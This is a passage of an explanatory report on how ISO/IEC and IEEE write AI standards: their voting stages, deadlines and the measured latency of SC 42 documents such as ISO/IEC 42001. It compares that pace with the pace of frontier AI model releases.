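# How fast international technical standards are written compared with how fast frontier AI models are released

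## What are international technical standards, and why do AI rules lean on them?

A technical standard is a document that sets out a common way of doing something that many people do repeatedly. It might specify the dimensions of a bank card, the signals a phone exchanges with a mast, or the drop test for a cycle helmet. The World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* defines a standard more narrowly, as a document from a recognised body that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for products and production methods "for common and repeated use". Compliance with a standard is voluntary under the agreement, and a document with compulsory requirements is a "technical regulation".

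A standard gains legal force only when somebody cites it, whether a buyer in a contract, a parliament in a statute or a group of states in a treaty. The World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations*, part of its World Development Report 2025, gives the example of Recommendations published by the radio arm of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) on matters such as the use of the radio spectrum. Most are voluntary, but a Recommendation becomes binding once the Radio Regulations, a treaty among ITU's member states, incorporate it by reference.

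Lawmakers have begun to use standards in a similar way for AI. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets broad duties for providers of AI systems and leaves much of the technical detail to European standards bodies. But standards bodies work by consensus, which usually takes years, while leading AI companies release new models every few months.

### Who writes them

ITU dates from 1865, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) from 1906 and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) from 1947. ITU is an intergovernmental organisation, while ISO and IEC are federations of national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) in the United States. According to the World Bank, ISO has 130 full members and has developed more than 20,000 standards. In committees that ISO and IEC run jointly, including the one for AI, each participating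 country has one vote.

National bodies nominate the experts who draft ISO standards in working groups, and most of these experts come from companies. In ISO's 13 committees for information technology, graphics and photography, 69% of members come from industry, 17% from academia and 9% from government. An engineer at an AI company can thus write part of an ISO standard, but her country casts the vote on it.

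Other bodies count votes differently. IEEE SA, the standards arm of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, gives one vote to each person in some projects and one vote to each company or other organisation in others. About one project in five used the second method around 2021. In 3GPP, the partnership that develops mobile network standards, companies propose and negotiate the text themselves, as members of the regional telecommunications bodies that make up the partnership.

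The central committee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which sits under the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology. According to ISO, it was created in 2017, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) dates its first meeting to April 2018. SC 42 writes AI standards and advises ISO and IEC committees that deal with AI in other fields, such as medical equipment or railways. ANSI runs its secretariat. IEEE, ITU, the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development have liaison status, which lets them contribute without a vote.

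IEEE has a separate series on AI ethics, numbered from 7000 upwards. IEEE SA's *Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (AIS)* lists, among others, a model process for addressing ethical concerns during design (IEEE 7000), a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems (IEEE 7001) and one on algorithmic bias (IEEE 7003). In Europe, two regional bodies that usually act together as CEN-CENELEC have a joint AI committee, JTC 21, which writes standards to support the AI Act and cooperates with SC 42. ITU-T, ITU's arm for telecommunication standards, works mainly on networks and their security, and its AI work grows out of that work.

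### What counts as consensus

The ISO/IEC Directives, which govern technical work in both organisations, define consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned (ISO/IEC, 2026). This is looser than the everyday meaning, which is close to unanimity. The definition also requires the committee to have tried to consider everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments.

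An objection counts as "sustained" only if its holders voice it at a minuted meeting and keep to it, if they make up an important part of the interests concerned, and if it is incompatible with what the rest of the committee accepts. The committee's leaders judge whether an objection meets these conditions. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but if they fail, they can record it and continue, and the objectors can appeal. When there is doubt about consensus on a revised draft, a two-thirds majority of the participating members who vote can be enough to send it to the formal national ballots, which have their own counting rules.

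So one country cannot veto a standard, but it can take up a lot of the committee's time, because ISO and IEC require committees to respond to every comment they receive.

### Why trade law gives standards weight

The WTO agreement gives governments reasons to use international standards instead of writing their own. Under Article 2.4, a member country that needs a technical regulation must use the relevant international standard as a basis for it, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the country's legitimate aim. Under Article 2.5, if a regulation serves a listed aim such as safety or national security and accords with the international standard, other members must presume that it doesn't create an unnecessary obstacle to trade until someone proves otherwise. If a country departs from the standard, or regulates where none exists, and its rule may significantly affect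 trade, it must publish an early notice, notify the other members and take their comments into account. It may postpone these steps when an urgent problem of safety, health, the environment or national security arises.

Article 2.4 also covers standards whose completion is "imminent". An unfinished standard can therefore constrain a national regulator, so the speed at which a committee works has legal as well as practical consequences.

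It is less clear how far this applies to AI, because the agreement covers products but not services. Software inside a car or a medical scanner is covered as part of the product, but a model that a company offers only as an online service may well not be.

Nor does the agreement list the bodies whose standards count as international. In November 2000 the WTO committee that oversees it adopted six principles for developing such standards, and their full text appears in the WTO's *TBT Committee decisions and recommendations since 1 January 1995* (2017):

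- Transparency: the body gives early notice of new work, makes drafts available and allows adequate time for written comments.
- Openness: the relevant bodies of all WTO members can join, without discrimination, and can take part at every stage.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process favours no supplier, country or region, and it seeks to reconcile conflicting arguments.
- Effectiveness and relevance: standards respond to regulatory and market needs and to scientific and technological developments, and the body has procedures for finding and reviewing obsolete ones.
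- Coherence: bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting each other's work.
- Development dimension: bodies look for practical ways to help developing countries participate.

ISO and IEC say their procedures safeguard these principles. IEEE SA considers its own standards to satisfy all six and to be fully acceptable as international standards. The WTO keeps no register of approved bodies, so this is IEEE SA's own assessment.

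The principles can conflict over speed. Giving notice, taking comments, reconciling arguments and including countries with few experts to send all take time. Yet under the fourth principle, standards should keep up with science. The WTO text does not rank the six principles, so a body that cut consultation to keep pace with a fast-moving technology would risk the status that makes its standards worth citing.

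### The division of labour

A law or treaty that relies on a standard states a duty and leaves the method to the standard. For example, a statute might require an AI system to be robust, meaning that small disturbances in its input should not disrupt its performance. That requirement is short enough for a parliament to debate, but it gives a developer almost no guidance on how to meet it. A standard can specify which disturbances to apply, how many trials to run, and how to report the failures.

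The split has practical advantages. People who know the technology write the technical part. Several countries can cite the same document, so a developer doesn't face a different test in each market. A committee can also revise the method without parliament having to amend the statute, provided that the law cites the standard in a way that covers later versions.

One objection to relying on standards, however quickly they are written, is that whoever picks the test decides much of what a legal duty means in practice. A lenient test can leave a strict statute with little effect. Voters do not choose the members of a standards committee, and most of those members work for the industry in question.

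The case for delegating technical details to standards bodies has to account for the pacing problem, the tendency of rules to fall behind the technology they govern. Legislators and treaty negotiators need years to agree on a text, and by the time it takes effect, engineers may have changed the technology it describes.

### Latency and cadence

"Slow" can refer here to latency or cadence. Latency is the time from approval of a standards project to publication of the standard. Cadence is the time between successive editions of the same standard or releases of the same product.

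Latency can be much longer than cadence. A ten-year-old whisky has a latency of ten years, but a distillery can bottle a new batch every year, a cadence of one year, because it fills fresh casks while older ones mature. A standards body can likewise have a cadence shorter than its latency if it starts on the next edition before finishing the current one.

Latency and cadence both affect how out of date a standard is when people use it. Suppose a committee fixes the technical content on the day it starts. With latency L and cadence C, each edition is L years old when it comes out and L + C years old just before the next one replaces it, so its average age in use is L + C/2. A latency of three years with yearly editions gives an average of three and a half years. A latency of one year with an edition every five years gives the same average, but the content is six years old by the time it is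 replaced. In practice, committees keep changing their drafts for much of the project, so these figures are upper bounds.

The number of standards a body publishes does not indicate either quantity. ISO issued 1,126 new standards in 2024, about three a day. For standards begun in 2015 or later, the World Bank found that average development times ranged from 2.0 years in food and agriculture to 3.2 years in security, safety and risk, counting from the request for a standard, which comes somewhat before the project is approved. The 1,126 documents cover different subjects, so a regulator who has cited one of them gains nothing when the others are published.

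### Four kinds of AI standard

How much staleness does harm depends on what the document contains.

A terminology standard, such as SC 42's ISO/IEC 22989 on AI concepts and terminology, defines terms. Such standards go out of date slowly. New kinds of system need new entries, but a sound definition of "training data" remains usable through several generations of models.

A management-system standard sets out how an organisation runs its processes, such as who is responsible for risk, what records staff keep and how often audits happen. ISO/IEC 42001 is one for AI. It too should age slowly, because a company can hold a risk review before releasing any kind of model. But this generality also makes the standard less useful to regulators, who may learn that a company follows an orderly process without learning whether its model is safe.

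Test methods go out of date faster because each one suits a particular type of system. ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to use formal methods, which are techniques of mathematical proof, to assess the robustness of neural networks. Another project that ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists concerns the performance of machine-learning classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. A procedure for checking whether a program labels images correctly is of little use for evaluating a system that writes software and operates a computer by itself.

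A performance threshold attaches a pass mark to a test, for instance a maximum rate at which a model may comply with dangerous requests. This kind of standard probably goes out of date fastest. It stops being useful when the test does, and it may stop sooner if every developer meets the mark or new evidence shows that the mark was too lenient. Performance thresholds also seem to be rare. None of the project titles in the summaries of SC 42's meetings from April 2020 to April 2023 mentions a pass mark, although a title is weak evidence of what a document will contain.

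The WTO agreement and the six principles both favor requirements about performance over requirements about design. For most goods, this helps a rule last. A rule that a door must resist fire for 30 minutes still applies when door materials change, because there is a settled way to test fire resistance. Methods for measuring the performance of frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at their release) are still changing, so a performance requirement for them may become outdated as quickly as a design requirement.

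States that wanted a treaty on frontier models could write the lasting duties into the treaty and leave the tests and thresholds, which go out of date fastest, to a standards body. This might let the rules keep up with new models, or it might only move the delay from the treaty negotiations to the standards committee. The outcome depends on how long AI standards take to write, how many models are released in the meantime, and what happens to the treaty when the committee revises a standard.

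## How does a consensus standard get made, and how fast do the rules allow?

An International Standard goes through up to seven stages, and ISO and IEC fix the length of most of the votes and consultations involved. The rules are in Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives, whose 2026 edition applies to all ISO and IEC committees, including SC 42. The fixed periods add up to about six months, which is the shortest time a standard could take if writing it took no time at all. The World Bank found averages of two to three years, at least four times as long, so the minimum ballot periods explain only a small part of the delay.

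### The stages

Work on a new subject can start as a preliminary work item, under clause 2.2 of the ISO/IEC Directives. The committee uses this optional stage to study a subject that is too immature for a standard, or to write an outline. The stage has no target dates, but the ISO or IEC central office removes the item if the committee has not turned it into a proposal within 24 months.

A formal proposal (clause 2.3) can come from a national body, another committee or certain partner organisations. The proposer supplies a first draft if possible and an outline if not. The committee's participating members, the countries signed up to take an active part, have 12 weeks to vote, or eight if the chair shortens the ballot. The proposal needs a two-thirds majority of those voting. Five of the countries in favour must also nominate experts to do the work, or four if the committee has 16 or fewer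 participating members. A no vote is not counted if the country gives no reason for it.

Experts in a working group then write a working draft (clause 2.4). This stage has no ballot and no time limit of its own, and it ends when the experts reach consensus on the text.

The committee draft comes next (clause 2.5). Countries have eight weeks to comment on it, or up to 16 if the chair allows. Within four weeks of the closing date, the secretariat compiles the comments and proposes to discuss them at a meeting, circulate a revised draft, or move to the next stage. If two participating members object to either of the last two options, the committee must hold a meeting. If members don't agree at the meeting, another draft follows within 12 weeks, and the process repeats until the chair judges there is consensus or the committee gives up. The chair can skip the committee stage unless that would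 compromise consensus or the quality of the text.

The enquiry (clause 2.6) is a 12-week vote open to all national bodies, including those that take no part in the committee. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count. So if only participating members vote, the draft needs three-quarters in favour, and the two-thirds test makes no difference. If 30 countries vote, eight votes against are enough to block the draft.

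A draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. If the committee makes technical changes, it either repeats the enquiry with an eight-week vote or sends out a final draft for a six-week vote with the same majorities (clause 2.7). Nobody can make technical changes to the final draft, and the central office files any comments for the next revision. The office then has six weeks to publish the standard (clause 2.8).

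This sets a minimum age for a standard's content on the day of publication. If the standard goes through the final vote, its newest content is about six weeks old at best, or 24 weeks old if the central office uses all the time it has to send out the draft and publish the standard. Skipping the final vote raises the minimum to about 18 weeks, because the committee must then publish the same technical content that countries received at the start of the enquiry. That content is about 34 weeks old if the secretariat also uses the 16 weeks it has to prepare the final text.

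### Adding up the weeks

The table gives the fixed periods in weeks for three cases, with the clause that sets each one. It leaves out drafting time.

| Step | Clause | Fastest case | Default consultations | One pass, every allowance used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal ballot | 2.3.4 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Reporting the result | 2.3.6 | – | – | 6 |
| Comments on committee draft | 2.5.3 | skipped | 8 | 16 |
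| Compiling the comments | 2.5.4 | – | – | 4 |
| Submitting the enquiry draft | 2.5.8 | – | – | 16 |
| Enquiry vote | 2.6.1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Preparing the final text | 2.6.6 | – | – | 16 |
| Sending out the final draft | 2.7.1 | – | – | 12 |
| Final vote | 2.7.1 | skipped | 6 | 6 |
| Publication | 2.8.1 | 6 | – | 6 |
| **Total** | | **26** | **38** | **106** |

The middle case counts only the four periods in which countries vote or comment. Publication can add six weeks, for a total of 44 weeks. The last column totals just over two years, but the process can take longer because a committee that cannot agree on its first committee draft circulates another, and only the overall deadline limits how often it can do this.

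Latency excludes the proposal ballot. From the close of that ballot to publication, the three cases take 18, 32 and 94 weeks.

### Deadlines

Under clause 2.1.6.1, the central office cancels any project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months of entering the work programme, or the enquiry stage six months before that limit. A full International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. Time that laboratories spend checking whether they get matching results from a draft method does not count toward the limit.

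The rules leave experts most of the permitted time for drafting. A committee that used all the time allowed for the committee and enquiry stages would spend 64 weeks on them and have about 21 months left to draft. One that skipped the committee stage could draft for up to 30 months.

Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, told ISO's committees that the new edition would appear on 1 July 2026 and take effect on 5 October. Projects past the 36-month limit face cancellation from that date, while those that already had an extension automatically move to 36 months plus 12, according to 濱岡 (2026) in *ISO/IEC Directives Part1 2026年版の改訂ポイント*, a briefing from the Japanese Standards Association.

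Until then, SC 42 worked under the 2024 rules for the joint information technology committee. Committees could choose a track of 18, 24 or 36 months, each ending at publication. The enquiry draft was due 12 months before the end of the track, and a project could get one extension of up to nine months.

The single new limit gives SC 42 projects more time than the old rules did. Rossi describes it as stricter, which is true compared with the Directives' old general backstop of five years. The 36 months now run to the approval stage, and distribution, voting and publication can take another 24 weeks, so a project can last about 41 and a half months, compared with 36 on the longest previous track. With extensions, the maximum is about 53 and a half months, up from 45. A subject that first spends the full 24 months as a preliminary item could take nearly six years to become a standard, even without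 an extension.

The ballots have become shorter. The 2024 rules allowed eight weeks for translation before the enquiry vote and eight weeks for the final vote. The new edition drops the translation period and cuts the final vote to six weeks, which saves ten weeks. It also limits preliminary items to two years, down from the three ISO used to allow.

A long-time member of the joint subcommittee on information security predicts in ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives* that the deadlines will make standards less mature if experts run out of time to resolve comments. The member adds that the 24-month limit on preliminary items may favour nearly finished proposals over more innovative ones, and that a country that dislikes a project could stall it with side issues until the central office cancels it.

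The last of these might work because two participating members are enough to force a meeting on a committee draft. But the chair can record an objection and carry on, so opponents would need either a sympathetic chair or enough votes to defeat the draft at the enquiry. The committee can also publish a stalled text as a lighter kind of document. The author, who admits to a jaundiced view, gives no example of a country delaying a project until it was cancelled, even though the old tracks also ended in automatic cancellation. The new rules have been in force for only two months, too short a time to tell whether they will change anyone's behaviour.

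### Quicker documents

Clause 3 of the ISO/IEC Directives covers three lighter kinds of document. None needs an enquiry, the committee stage is optional, and each goes to a single eight-week approval ballot.

A Technical Specification is for subjects that are still developing, or for drafts that failed to become International Standards. It can contain requirements. A new one starts with the same proposal ballot as an International Standard. Two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve both starting the work and publishing the result. The two ballots together take at least 16 weeks. If the committee makes technical changes after the approval ballot, it has to vote again. Committees can publish competing Technical Specifications with different solutions, as long as none conflicts with an existing International Standard.

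A Publicly Available Specification meets an urgent market need. It too can contain requirements, but a simple majority is enough to start it and to publish it. If an outside organisation has already published the text, the chair alone can call the ballot, so the only fixed wait before approval is eight weeks. The specification lapses after six years unless the committee converts it into another type of document.

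A Technical Report also needs only a simple majority. It contains information, such as a survey of current practice, but no requirements or recommendations, so a company cannot comply with it.

Annex F also provides a short route to a full International Standard, by which a committee can adopt a document that another organisation has already published. The proposal must first win a two-thirds majority in a four-week ballot. The document then goes through the ordinary 12-week enquiry and, if it passes, is published within six weeks. That makes 22 weeks, four fewer than the fastest case for a new text. An organisation that expects to submit several documents can apply for Recognized Submitter status, which requires a separate eight-week ballot.

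If comments in the enquiry call for immediate changes, the adoption process stops, and the document can continue only through the normal stages. This new procedure replaces two older ones, the fast track and the joint committee's own route for outside specifications. The 22 weeks exclude the time the other organisation took to write the document, so the full process takes longer.

### Keeping a standard up to date

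Under the new rules, every document has a stability date, until which users can expect it to stay the same. For the first edition of an International Standard, it can be at most five years away. Before that date, the committee reviews the document and confirms, changes or withdraws it. Each confirmation can set a new date up to 12 years ahead, so a committee could review a standard after five years and not again until year 17. The 2024 rules required a review at least every five years. The new rules start on 1 May 2027, according to Rossi. 濱岡 notes that in the meantime, committees finish the reviews they have begun but have started no new ones since 5 October 2026.

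A committee can decide to revise a standard at any time, without waiting for the stability date. It needs a proposal ballot only for a new document. A revision still has to go through the other stages, which take at least 18 weeks on top of the drafting.

An ISO committee can start the next edition of a standard once the current one reaches the enquiry stage. If it started every edition at that point, the interval between editions would be shorter than the time each one takes from start to publication. The difference would be the time from enquiry to publication, which is between 18 and 52 weeks for a draft that passes first time.

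A committee can make smaller changes through an amendment, which opens only part of the text for comment but goes through the same stages as a revision. A standard can have two amendments, and a third requires a new edition. Corrections are quicker, but they can only fix mistakes or ambiguities that could lead someone to apply the standard wrongly or unsafely. ISO/IEC do not allow them for information that has gone out of date since publication. Committees can also publish clarifications, and the responsible group has four weeks to answer a request that it accepts, but a clarification cannot change a requirement. So if a new kind of model makes a test obsolete, the committee needs at least an amendment to change it.

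A committee can ask for a maintenance agency, one of two special arrangements for documents that need frequent changes. The agency keeps the document current and can issue updates itself if the ISO and IEC management boards specifically authorise it to.

The alternative, in Annex R, is to keep the standard as a database of separate items, such as symbols, terms or data sheets. Someone who wants to add or alter an item files a change request. The responsible experts normally have up to four weeks to prepare it and eight weeks to comment on it. Revising the request can take four more weeks, followed by a six-week vote with the usual majorities, up to four weeks for reporting the result and two for publication. These periods add up to 28 weeks. This is slower than the fastest case for a whole new standard but more realistic, and a dispute over one item doesn't have to hold up the others. Purely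 editorial changes skip the comments and the vote. The database has no stability date, and the committee reviews it continuously.

### How IEEE compares

IEEE has no national ballots. According to IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, a committee applies to the board for authorisation, which lasts four years. The board can extend it by one or more years, and the manual gives no upper limit. This is much more lenient than the 36 months allowed by ISO and IEC.

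When the draft is ready, the committee invites interested people or organisations to join a voting group and keeps the invitation open for at least 15 days. No single interest, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of the group. The first ballot lasts at least 30 days. Three-quarters of the group must return a ballot, and three-quarters of those voting for or against must approve the draft. The ballot is invalid if 30% or more abstain. After substantive changes, or if objections remain, the committee holds a further ballot of at least ten days. Once a draft has 75% approval, the committee can set aside comments on parts of the text that have not changed and are not in dispute.

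A 60-day public review starts on the same day as the first ballot. The IEEE board meets quarterly, and the committee must submit its text 40 days before a meeting, or 50 days before the last one of the year. If the committee waits for the review to close, the steps from invitation to board approval take at least 115 days. A standard could therefore be approved two meetings after the board authorised the project, or about six months later. The fastest ISO and IEC case takes 18 weeks from project approval to publication. The IEEE procedure is therefore no faster under the rules, although each further ballot takes ten days, while ISO and IEC require weeks.

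IEEE SA expects committees to revise their standards within ten years of approval. For technologies too new for that schedule, it offers trial-use standards. These go through the same ballots, so they aren't published any sooner, but they expire three years after publication. Users can comment for up to the first two years, and the committee must consider their comments before putting a permanent version to the vote.

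## How long have AI standards actually taken?

SC 42 has typically taken about three and a half years to turn an approved project into an International Standard. Its Technical Reports have mostly been quicker, but one of its Technical Specifications took more than four years.

### Ten documents

The table gives the main dates for ten SC 42 documents. Technical Reports and Technical Specifications have no enquiry stage, so the enquiry column is blank for them.

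| Document | Project approved | Enquiry draft | Published | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, terminology | by Apr 2018 | by Sep 2021 | 19 Jul 2022 | 51 |
| ISO/IEC 23053, machine-learning framework | by Apr 2018 | by Sep 2021 | 20 Jun 2022 | 50 |
| ISO/IEC 23894, risk management | 13 Feb 2019 | Jan 2022 | 6 Feb 2023 | 48 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, management system | 26 Aug 2020 | 9 Nov 2022 | 18 Dec 2023 | 40 |
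| ISO/IEC 42005, impact assessment | 9 Aug 2022 | Feb 2024 | 28 May 2025 | 34 |
| TR 24028, trustworthiness | Oct 2018 | – | May 2020 | 19 |
| TR 24029-1, robustness of neural networks | Oct 2018 | – | Mar 2021 | 29 |
| TR 24030, use cases | Oct 2018 | – | May 2021 | 31 |
| TS 4213, performance of classifiers | 1 Jul 2020 | – | Jul 2022 to Feb 2023 | 25–31 |
| TS 6254, explainability | 11 Feb 2021 | – | after May 2025 | over 51 |

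The median latency is 37 months, with a range of 19 to more than 51 months. The median is 48 months for the five International Standards and 29 months for the three Technical Reports.

The five International Standards are those ISO promotes together on its page for ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). The three reports are all the AI reports the committee had published by September 2021, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2021), which also gives most of the approval dates. One of the two Technical Specifications was developed quickly and the other slowly. Their publication dates are estimates based on their positions in a reseller's catalogue, iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, which lists the committee's documents from newest to oldest. For example, TS 6254 is listed as newer than the impact-assessment standard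 of May 2025.

Some of the starting dates are uncertain. The terminology standard and the machine-learning framework were already approved projects when SC 42 took them on at its first meeting, so their latencies of 51 and 50 months are minimums. For the risk-management standard, ISO's catalogue, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, gives an approval date of 6 June 2019, four months later than SC 42 does. Using that date would cut the latency from 48 months to 44.

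Most of the time went on the work before the enquiry. SC 42 took 26 months to bring the management-system standard to an enquiry draft and 13 more to publish it. The risk-management standard took 35 months to reach the enquiry draft, which the British standards body BSI issued as *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Risk management* (2022), and about another year to reach publication. The time for the impact-assessment standard was more evenly divided, with about 18 months before the enquiry draft and 15 after it. This fits the rules, which leave most of the permitted time for drafting.

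The management-system standard also shows how easily a new technology can miss the main drafting period. Its enquiry draft dates from 9 November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then the experts had settled the structure and most of the text, though countries could still raise generative AI in their comments.

SC 42 missed its deadline for that standard by nearly four months and met its deadline for ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) ten weeks early. Both deadlines were 36 months after approval.

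### A larger sample

Ten selected documents could give a misleading picture, so it helps to follow every project SC 42 had active in September 2021. There were 24: 15 International Standards, four Technical Specifications, four Technical Reports and one preliminary item. By June 2026, ISO and IEC had published all 24, one of them under a new number.

SC 42's own papers and the order of iTeh's list give a range of possible publication dates for 11 of the 15 International Standards. The median latency for all 15 would be 40 months if those 11 came out on their earliest possible dates, and 44 months if they came out on their latest. The five standards in the table therefore took somewhat longer than is typical for the committee, mainly because they include its first two projects.

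SC 42 appears slower than ISO as a whole. Its median is 3.3 to 3.7 years, while the World Bank's averages for ISO are 2.0 to 3.2 years, even though the World Bank started counting earlier in the process. The comparison is rough because it uses a median for one and averages for the other, and because the World Bank's sample may still be missing the slowest recent projects.

The pandemic may have slowed SC 42 somewhat. It held its meetings online from 2020, and its plan mentions fatigue from too many overlapping calls. But attendance rose from about 150 people at physical meetings to more than 250 online.

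IEEE has been even slower with its standards on AI ethics. IEEE 7000 (ethics in design) and IEEE 7001 (transparency) each took about five years, from authorisation in 2016 to approval in 2021. IEEE 7003 (algorithmic bias) took more than seven, from 2017 to 2024. All three projects ran past their four-year authorisations and needed extensions.

### Time that latency leaves out

A subject may be on the committee's agenda long before it becomes an approved project. In April 2024, SC 42 registered preliminary items on the reliability of AI systems and on removing personal details from training data (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). More than two years later, the reliability document was a working draft and the other had only just become a formal project. A latency figure for either will leave out the time before the project was approved.

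Proposals can also fail and go to a second ballot. At the same meeting, SC 42 asked for a second ballot on a proposal for guidance on "lightweight" AI systems, over an objection from the United States. The document had reached the committee stage by June 2026. Its official development time will run from the successful ballot, so it will exclude the earlier attempt.

Figures for finished documents also leave out projects that are still running, which tend to be the slow ones. SC 42's targets from April 2024 can be compared with ISO's list of 22 June 2026:

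| Project | Target for publication | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use cases of human-machine teaming (Technical Report) | Apr 2025 | committee draft |
| Verification and validation of AI systems (Technical Specification) | Jul 2025 | second draft for approval |
| Evaluation of natural language processing | Oct 2025 | committee draft |
| Functional safety and AI, three parts (Technical Specification) | Apr 2026 | committee drafts |

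SC 42 missed all four targets. The verification project was due in July 2025 after 36 months, which implies that it started in July 2022 and was already nearly 47 months old. The project on natural language processing was more than eight months late and had not yet reached the enquiry stage. These delays make it hard to argue that the committee is speeding up, although the impact-assessment standard took 16 months less than the machine-learning framework.

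Project deadlines can change. At that meeting, SC 42 changed the timeframes of at least five projects, setting four of them to 36 months, the longest available at the time. Meeting a deadline is therefore weak evidence of speed unless the original deadline is known.

A sample of published documents would also leave out cancelled projects. None of the 24 projects from 2021 was cancelled, but that group excludes projects that SC 42 dropped earlier or started later. Two more of the preliminary subjects from April 2024 (labels describing the trustworthiness of AI systems and a fifth part of the robustness series) match no title in ISO's list two years later. That list does not show preliminary items, so the committee may have dropped these two or may still be studying them.

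### Adding generative AI to the dictionary

ISO and IEC published their AI terminology standard, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), four months before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Their joint AI subcommittee, SC 42, has since been working on an amendment to add terms for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content).

The committee's resolution of April 2024 moved "Amendment 1" to a 36-month timeframe, with consultation on a committee draft due to start by 26 October 2025 and publication due by 26 October 2026. Counting back 36 months from the publication deadline gives a start in late October 2023, about 11 months after ChatGPT's release. The resolution doesn't name the amendment's subject, but the title of the later draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* (2025), ends with "Generative AI".

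The new entries include "AI model", defined as a model used in an AI system, and "generative artificial intelligence". *Information technology* (2025), the draft's entry at the German standards body DIN, describes the change as the addition of terms relating to generative AI. SC 42 asked for the amendment to be free of charge, whereas ISO usually sells its standards.

At first the committee worked well ahead of its new schedule. The enquiry draft went out for comment in Britain on 25 August 2025, two months before the committee draft, an earlier stage, was due. Voting closed on 18 November, but seven months later, on 22 June 2026, ISO's catalogue still listed the amendment as being at the close-of-voting stage.

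By then, almost 43 months had passed since ChatGPT's release. The project had started about 11 months after the release, and the enquiry draft followed about 22 months later. The vote took only three months, and another seven had passed since it ended. If published on the target date, the new definitions would have come out 47 months after ChatGPT.

Companies could develop and sell generative AI without an ISO definition of it. The delay was more likely to harm other standards writers, because SC 42's documents build on each other. For instance, its standard on the life cycle of AI systems takes processes from both the terminology standard and the machine-learning framework. A committee writing about generative AI in the meantime had to define the term itself or wait.

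The framework is also being amended to cover generative AI, on the same timetable. Members began consulting on a committee draft, ISO/IEC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML) — Amendment 1* (2024), in October 2024, a year before the target date. In June 2026 this amendment, too, had not moved past the close of the enquiry vote.

SC 42 started a second amendment to the terminology standard before finishing the first. DIN dates the start of Amendment 2 to 26 October 2025, two years after the implied start of Amendment 1 and three weeks before the vote on Amendment 1 closed. If the committee kept starting an amendment every two years and took three years over each, it could publish one every two years. But the limit is two amendments, so the next change after these will need a new edition.

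### More documents, but few requirements

SC 42's output has grown quickly. In December 2020, ISO listed six published documents and 22 in development. In June 2026, it listed 43 published and 49 in development, while iTeh puts the published total at 45.

The number of AI standards grew even faster. Five of the six documents from 2020 were about big data, a programme SC 42 had taken over from an earlier group, and the sixth was the Technical Report on trustworthiness. Without the big-data documents, the total rose from one to 38 in five and a half years, or about seven new documents a year. The committee can publish that often because it works on dozens of documents at once.

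Some of these documents set no requirements that a company could comply with. At least 14 of the 43 are Technical Reports, which only provide information, and many of the International Standards contain only definitions or guidance. Of the five in the table, only the management-system standard sets requirements for organisations. The ones on risk management and impact assessment give guidance, which is of limited use to a regulator who wants a test that a developer can pass or fail.

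SC 42 updates individual documents much less often. TS 4213, on measuring the performance of classifiers, came out by February 2023. In April 2024, SC 42 asked for a ballot on a broader replacement, which had only just reached the enquiry stage in June 2026. The two editions will therefore be more than 40 months apart.

### What exists for general-purpose models and agents

None of the 43 published titles mentions generative AI, general-purpose models or agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision). Broad standards can still cover these systems without naming them in their titles. The management-system standard, for example, applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, including frontier model developers, but ISO says the standard does not address the details of particular applications.

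The published test methods are mostly for systems narrower than frontier models. TS 4213 covers only classifiers. Its replacement will add regression (predicting a number), clustering (grouping similar items) and recommendation, but its title does not mention generating text. Another Technical Specification covers unwanted bias in classification and regression. The long-delayed project on natural language processing comes closer because it sets out ways to measure the quality of a language system's results.

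Five of the 49 projects in development name generative AI in their titles. Two are the amendments to the terminology standard and the machine-learning framework. A third, a Technical Specification with guidance on the risks of generative AI, was at the committee stage in June 2026. The other two, on the quality of generative AI's output and on testing systems that answer written prompts with text, were newly registered.

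SC 42 had also registered a Technical Specification on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. The specification could matter for frontier models, depending on its final requirements. No project title mentions agents. The closest are three documents on human-machine teaming, including the collection of use cases that missed its April 2025 target.

The specification on testing prompt-based systems is probably the most relevant to the models that leading companies now sell. If SC 42 develops it as quickly as it did TS 4213, the faster of the two Technical Specifications in the table, it will be published around the second half of 2028.

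## How many frontier models arrive while one standard is being written?

SC 42's amendment adding generative AI to its terminology standard had a 36-month schedule, from late October 2023 to 26 October 2026. In that time OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released 31 flagship models: six in the first year, eight in the second and 17 in the third.

This compares the time it takes to write one standard with the time between model releases. It shows how often the product changed while the experts were writing about it, but not that AI companies work 31 times faster than committees, because each model also takes a long time to develop.

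### Which releases count

The count depends on the definition of a flagship, which here means a general-purpose model that had a new name or version number, was available to outside developers at least as a preview, and was the strongest model the company offered at the time. Strength is judged by the model's score on a capability index run by the research group Epoch AI or, for models without a score, by the company's own description and test results.

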